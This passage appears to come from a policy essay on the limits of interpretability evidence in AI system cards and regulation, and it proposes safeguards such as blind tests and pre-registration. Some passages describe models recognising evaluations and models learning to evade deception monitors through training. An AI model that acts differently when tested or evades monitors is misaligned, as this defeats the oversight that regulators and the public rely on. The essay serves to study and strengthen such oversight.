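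An explanation's errors can fall in the cases that matter most without anyone intending it. Anthropic's circuit graphs failed on scrambled words, probably because such text was rare in training. An auditor of a lender can measure fidelity separately for men and women, since she usually knows or can estimate each applicant's sex. But there is no complete list of the situations in which a language model is dangerous, so an auditor can't measure fidelity separately for all of them.

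Circuit tracing shows its gaps more clearly than a surrogate does. A surrogate gives an answer for every applicant without marking the ones it gets wrong, while a circuit graph includes error nodes wherever the replacement model failed. Anthropic's researchers also publish their reconstruction errors. But when a system card reports no alerts from deception features, readers can't tell from that result how often a deceptive thought would have activated one. This omission is likely to recur because it needs no bad intent and rare cases are hard to sample.

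### Models that recognise tests

Slack and colleagues had to build a test detector into their models, but recent Claude models recognise some tests without an added detector. The EU code lists a model's "ability to know if it is being evaluated" among possible sources of risk.

The condition already holds for evidence from behaviour, and Anthropic measured a modest effect in Opus 4.6. Findings about internals are a partial check on this problem, because they would fail in the same way only if a model's internal activity also looked more harmless than it should.

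This could happen through training if a developer penalised a model whenever a monitor detected features for deception. The model might learn to deceive less, or it might learn to deceive in a way the monitor can't detect. Researchers have shown that models can learn to evade such monitors, but there is no public evidence that a released model has done so. Developers can lower the risk by keeping the monitor's results out of training, but some of that information still gets in if engineers change the training data in response to an alert.

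Interpretability methods can also create unrealistic conditions. Steering can push a model's activations to levels that never occur in use, and Makelov and colleagues found a similar problem with patching.

A company could also deliberately show evaluators a different model from the one its customers use, as Uber showed officials a false version of its app. This seems unlikely, because many employees would have to know and any of them could report it. Overall, these failures could recur, and they would become more likely if developers trained their models against the monitors they cite as evidence.

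### Readers who can't judge the content

A feature label such as "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" seems easy to understand. If Anthropic reported that this feature was rarely active, readers might conclude that the model seldom does anything it represents as wrong. They would be repeating the law students' mistake about variables missing from the bail rules, because the feature could have missed many cases.

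The evidence on explanations is mixed, but it suggests that they persuade people most when the content is hard to check. Most readers of a system card would find its interpretability claims hard to check, though some may be sceptical of anything an AI company reports about itself.

The law students also had to judge the rules alone, whereas specialists such as Mowshowitz read each system card and publish objections. Officials may never see those objections. California's law requires only summaries of risk assessments, and qualifications are easily lost in a summary, as happened with Anthropic's own count of features. The failure is possible, but it is too early to call it likely, because no one has tested officials or members of the public on this kind of evidence.

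### Methods chosen by the company

Much interpretability work starts in what Bordt and colleagues call a cooperative context. An engineer at Anthropic who looks for signs of deception in a new model wants to find them if they exist. When the company later cites the same analysis to regulators or customers, the context becomes more adversarial, because the company wants to sell the model and so has a reason to choose which analyses to show.

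Outsiders can't check developers' interpretability findings as easily as a bank's explanations of its lending. A regulator who distrusts a bank's explanation can ignore it and compare the approval rates of men and women. There is no agreed measure of a model's honesty or safety, so an outsider can't ignore a developer's explanation and measure the result directly.

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal. Prediction is therefore one possible test of a developer's claim, and an outsider with ordinary access could check the results. If a developer claims to know why its model refuses some requests, for example, it could publish 100 new requests and predict which ones the model will refuse. Accurate predictions wouldn't prove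 the proposed mechanism, since a simple classifier might do just as well, but failed predictions would count against it. The system card findings described earlier did not come with a list of such predictions.

The rules vary in how much outside checking they allow. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

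Signatories of the EU code must give the EU's AI Office a report describing how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and the office can ask for more. Random sampling is a good way to prevent developers from hand-picking examples. The public gets only a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

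Even an office with full access needs people who can judge what it receives. In 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter wrote that the AI Office had an exceptional but small staff, and backed a proposal to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. The code also lets a developer go without outside evaluators if it searches early and can't find qualified ones, and there may be few qualified evaluators for interpretability.

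With closed models, the company usually picks its own method and the audience can't check it. Embedded evaluators could change this at Anthropic and OpenAI, but they have only just started, and those at OpenAI have less access than an employee.

### Boxes to tick

Lenders and insurers can meet their duties to explain with accurate documents that tell readers very little. This problem doesn't yet apply to interpretability evidence, because no law requires it. Developers do very different amounts of interpretability work, and Anthropic chose to devote about eight pages to steering Opus 4.6.

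The pattern could appear if legislators required interpretability evidence before there was agreement on what counts as good evidence. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes an American bill that would give an official 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. The bill is not law, and nothing suggests that the requirements would include interpretability.

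Rules can require audits and risk reports before reliable methods for producing them exist, and the same could happen with interpretability claims. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the most important requirements of a proposed federal framework rely on "methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist". If a law required an interpretability section in every system card, developers would write one whether or not their methods had found anything reliable, and a regulator who could only check that the section existed would have to accept it.

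Bordt and colleagues argued in 2022 that lawmakers should first decide what they want an explanation to achieve, because another mechanism may achieve it better. Someone who wants to know whether a model will help with a cyberattack can usually learn more by testing its abilities. Interpretability is more useful for finding out whether the model behaves the same when it isn't being observed. Lawmakers could ask for evidence on that question and let developers choose how to provide it, roughly as the EU code does.

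### Proposed safeguards

Before running an analysis, a developer could record the method, its settings and the result that would count against its claim. This would make it harder to choose among several adequate explanations afterwards. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou made a similar proposal for lenders, and Casper's ten predictions applied the idea from outside the developer.

Researchers have tried committing to some of their choices in advance. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels before measuring effects, but not the layers at which they intervened. Measure 7.2 of the EU code requires signatories to state the foreseeable conditions under which their case for releasing a model would no longer hold. This commits them on the overall argument but not on any particular analysis.

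Casper's main demand in 2024 was comparison with simpler methods, and researchers have since tried this more than any other safeguard. The simpler method did better in both Google DeepMind's comparison and *AxBench*, and Heap and colleagues used random networks as a baseline. A developer could include a comparison in its system card without revealing the model's weights. For example, it could report what happens when its researchers inhibit an unrelated direction by the same amount.

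In a blind test, an outside evaluator would train a hidden flaw into some copies of a developer's model, leave others unaltered, and ask the developer's team to tell them apart using the methods in its system card. With 20 copies, half of them flawed, a team that was guessing would get 15 or more right about 2% of the time. The test would show whether the methods miss important problems and, through the unaltered copies, how often they raise false alarms. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' auditor relies on a similar principle, since she knows the answers to some questions and the company doesn't.

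Marks and colleagues' hidden-objective experiment and *AuditBench* were blind tests, but there is no public report of outsiders giving a developer's team such a test on a model the developer sells. The EU code already lists model organisms as an evaluation method, so a signatory could include results from such a test in its report to the AI Office. The main weakness is that planted flaws may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally in training. Training each altered copy of a large model would also cost money, and the evaluator would need deep access to the model.

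Publishing failed analyses would help guard against selective reporting, because readers who know how many analyses a company ran can at least ask about the ones it left out. In Measure 7.3 of the EU code, signatories promise to report "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks" to the AI Office. The code defines a model evaluation broadly, as a technique for assessing such risks, so an analysis of a model's internals could count. The AI Office would then be entitled to unfavourable results as well as favourable ones, though the company would still judge first which were relevant. Transluce and Apollo, two of OpenAI's assessors, plan a modest version of this safeguard for their own work.

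Outsiders can't repeat an analysis of a frontier model, which is the biggest difference between these models and most of the credit models in the experiments. Access to weights addresses this, and the embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI are an early step towards it. From 2027, Illinois auditors will have a legal right to the materials they need. The Illinois act also has requirements for publishing the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

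Access is useful only if the evaluator is independent and free to publish. The EU code defines an independent evaluator as one with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. Under that definition, Accenture's joint business with Anthropic would at least raise a question about its independence. When an evaluator tests a model after its release, the code generally bars the developer from delaying or blocking publication for more than 30 business days.

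Developers reasonably worry that giving more people access makes the weights easier to steal. Having evaluators work on the company's premises and machines reduces that risk, but it makes them depend more on the company for information. Naming tests in advance and publishing failed analyses don't require outside access, so a developer could start doing both with its next system card.
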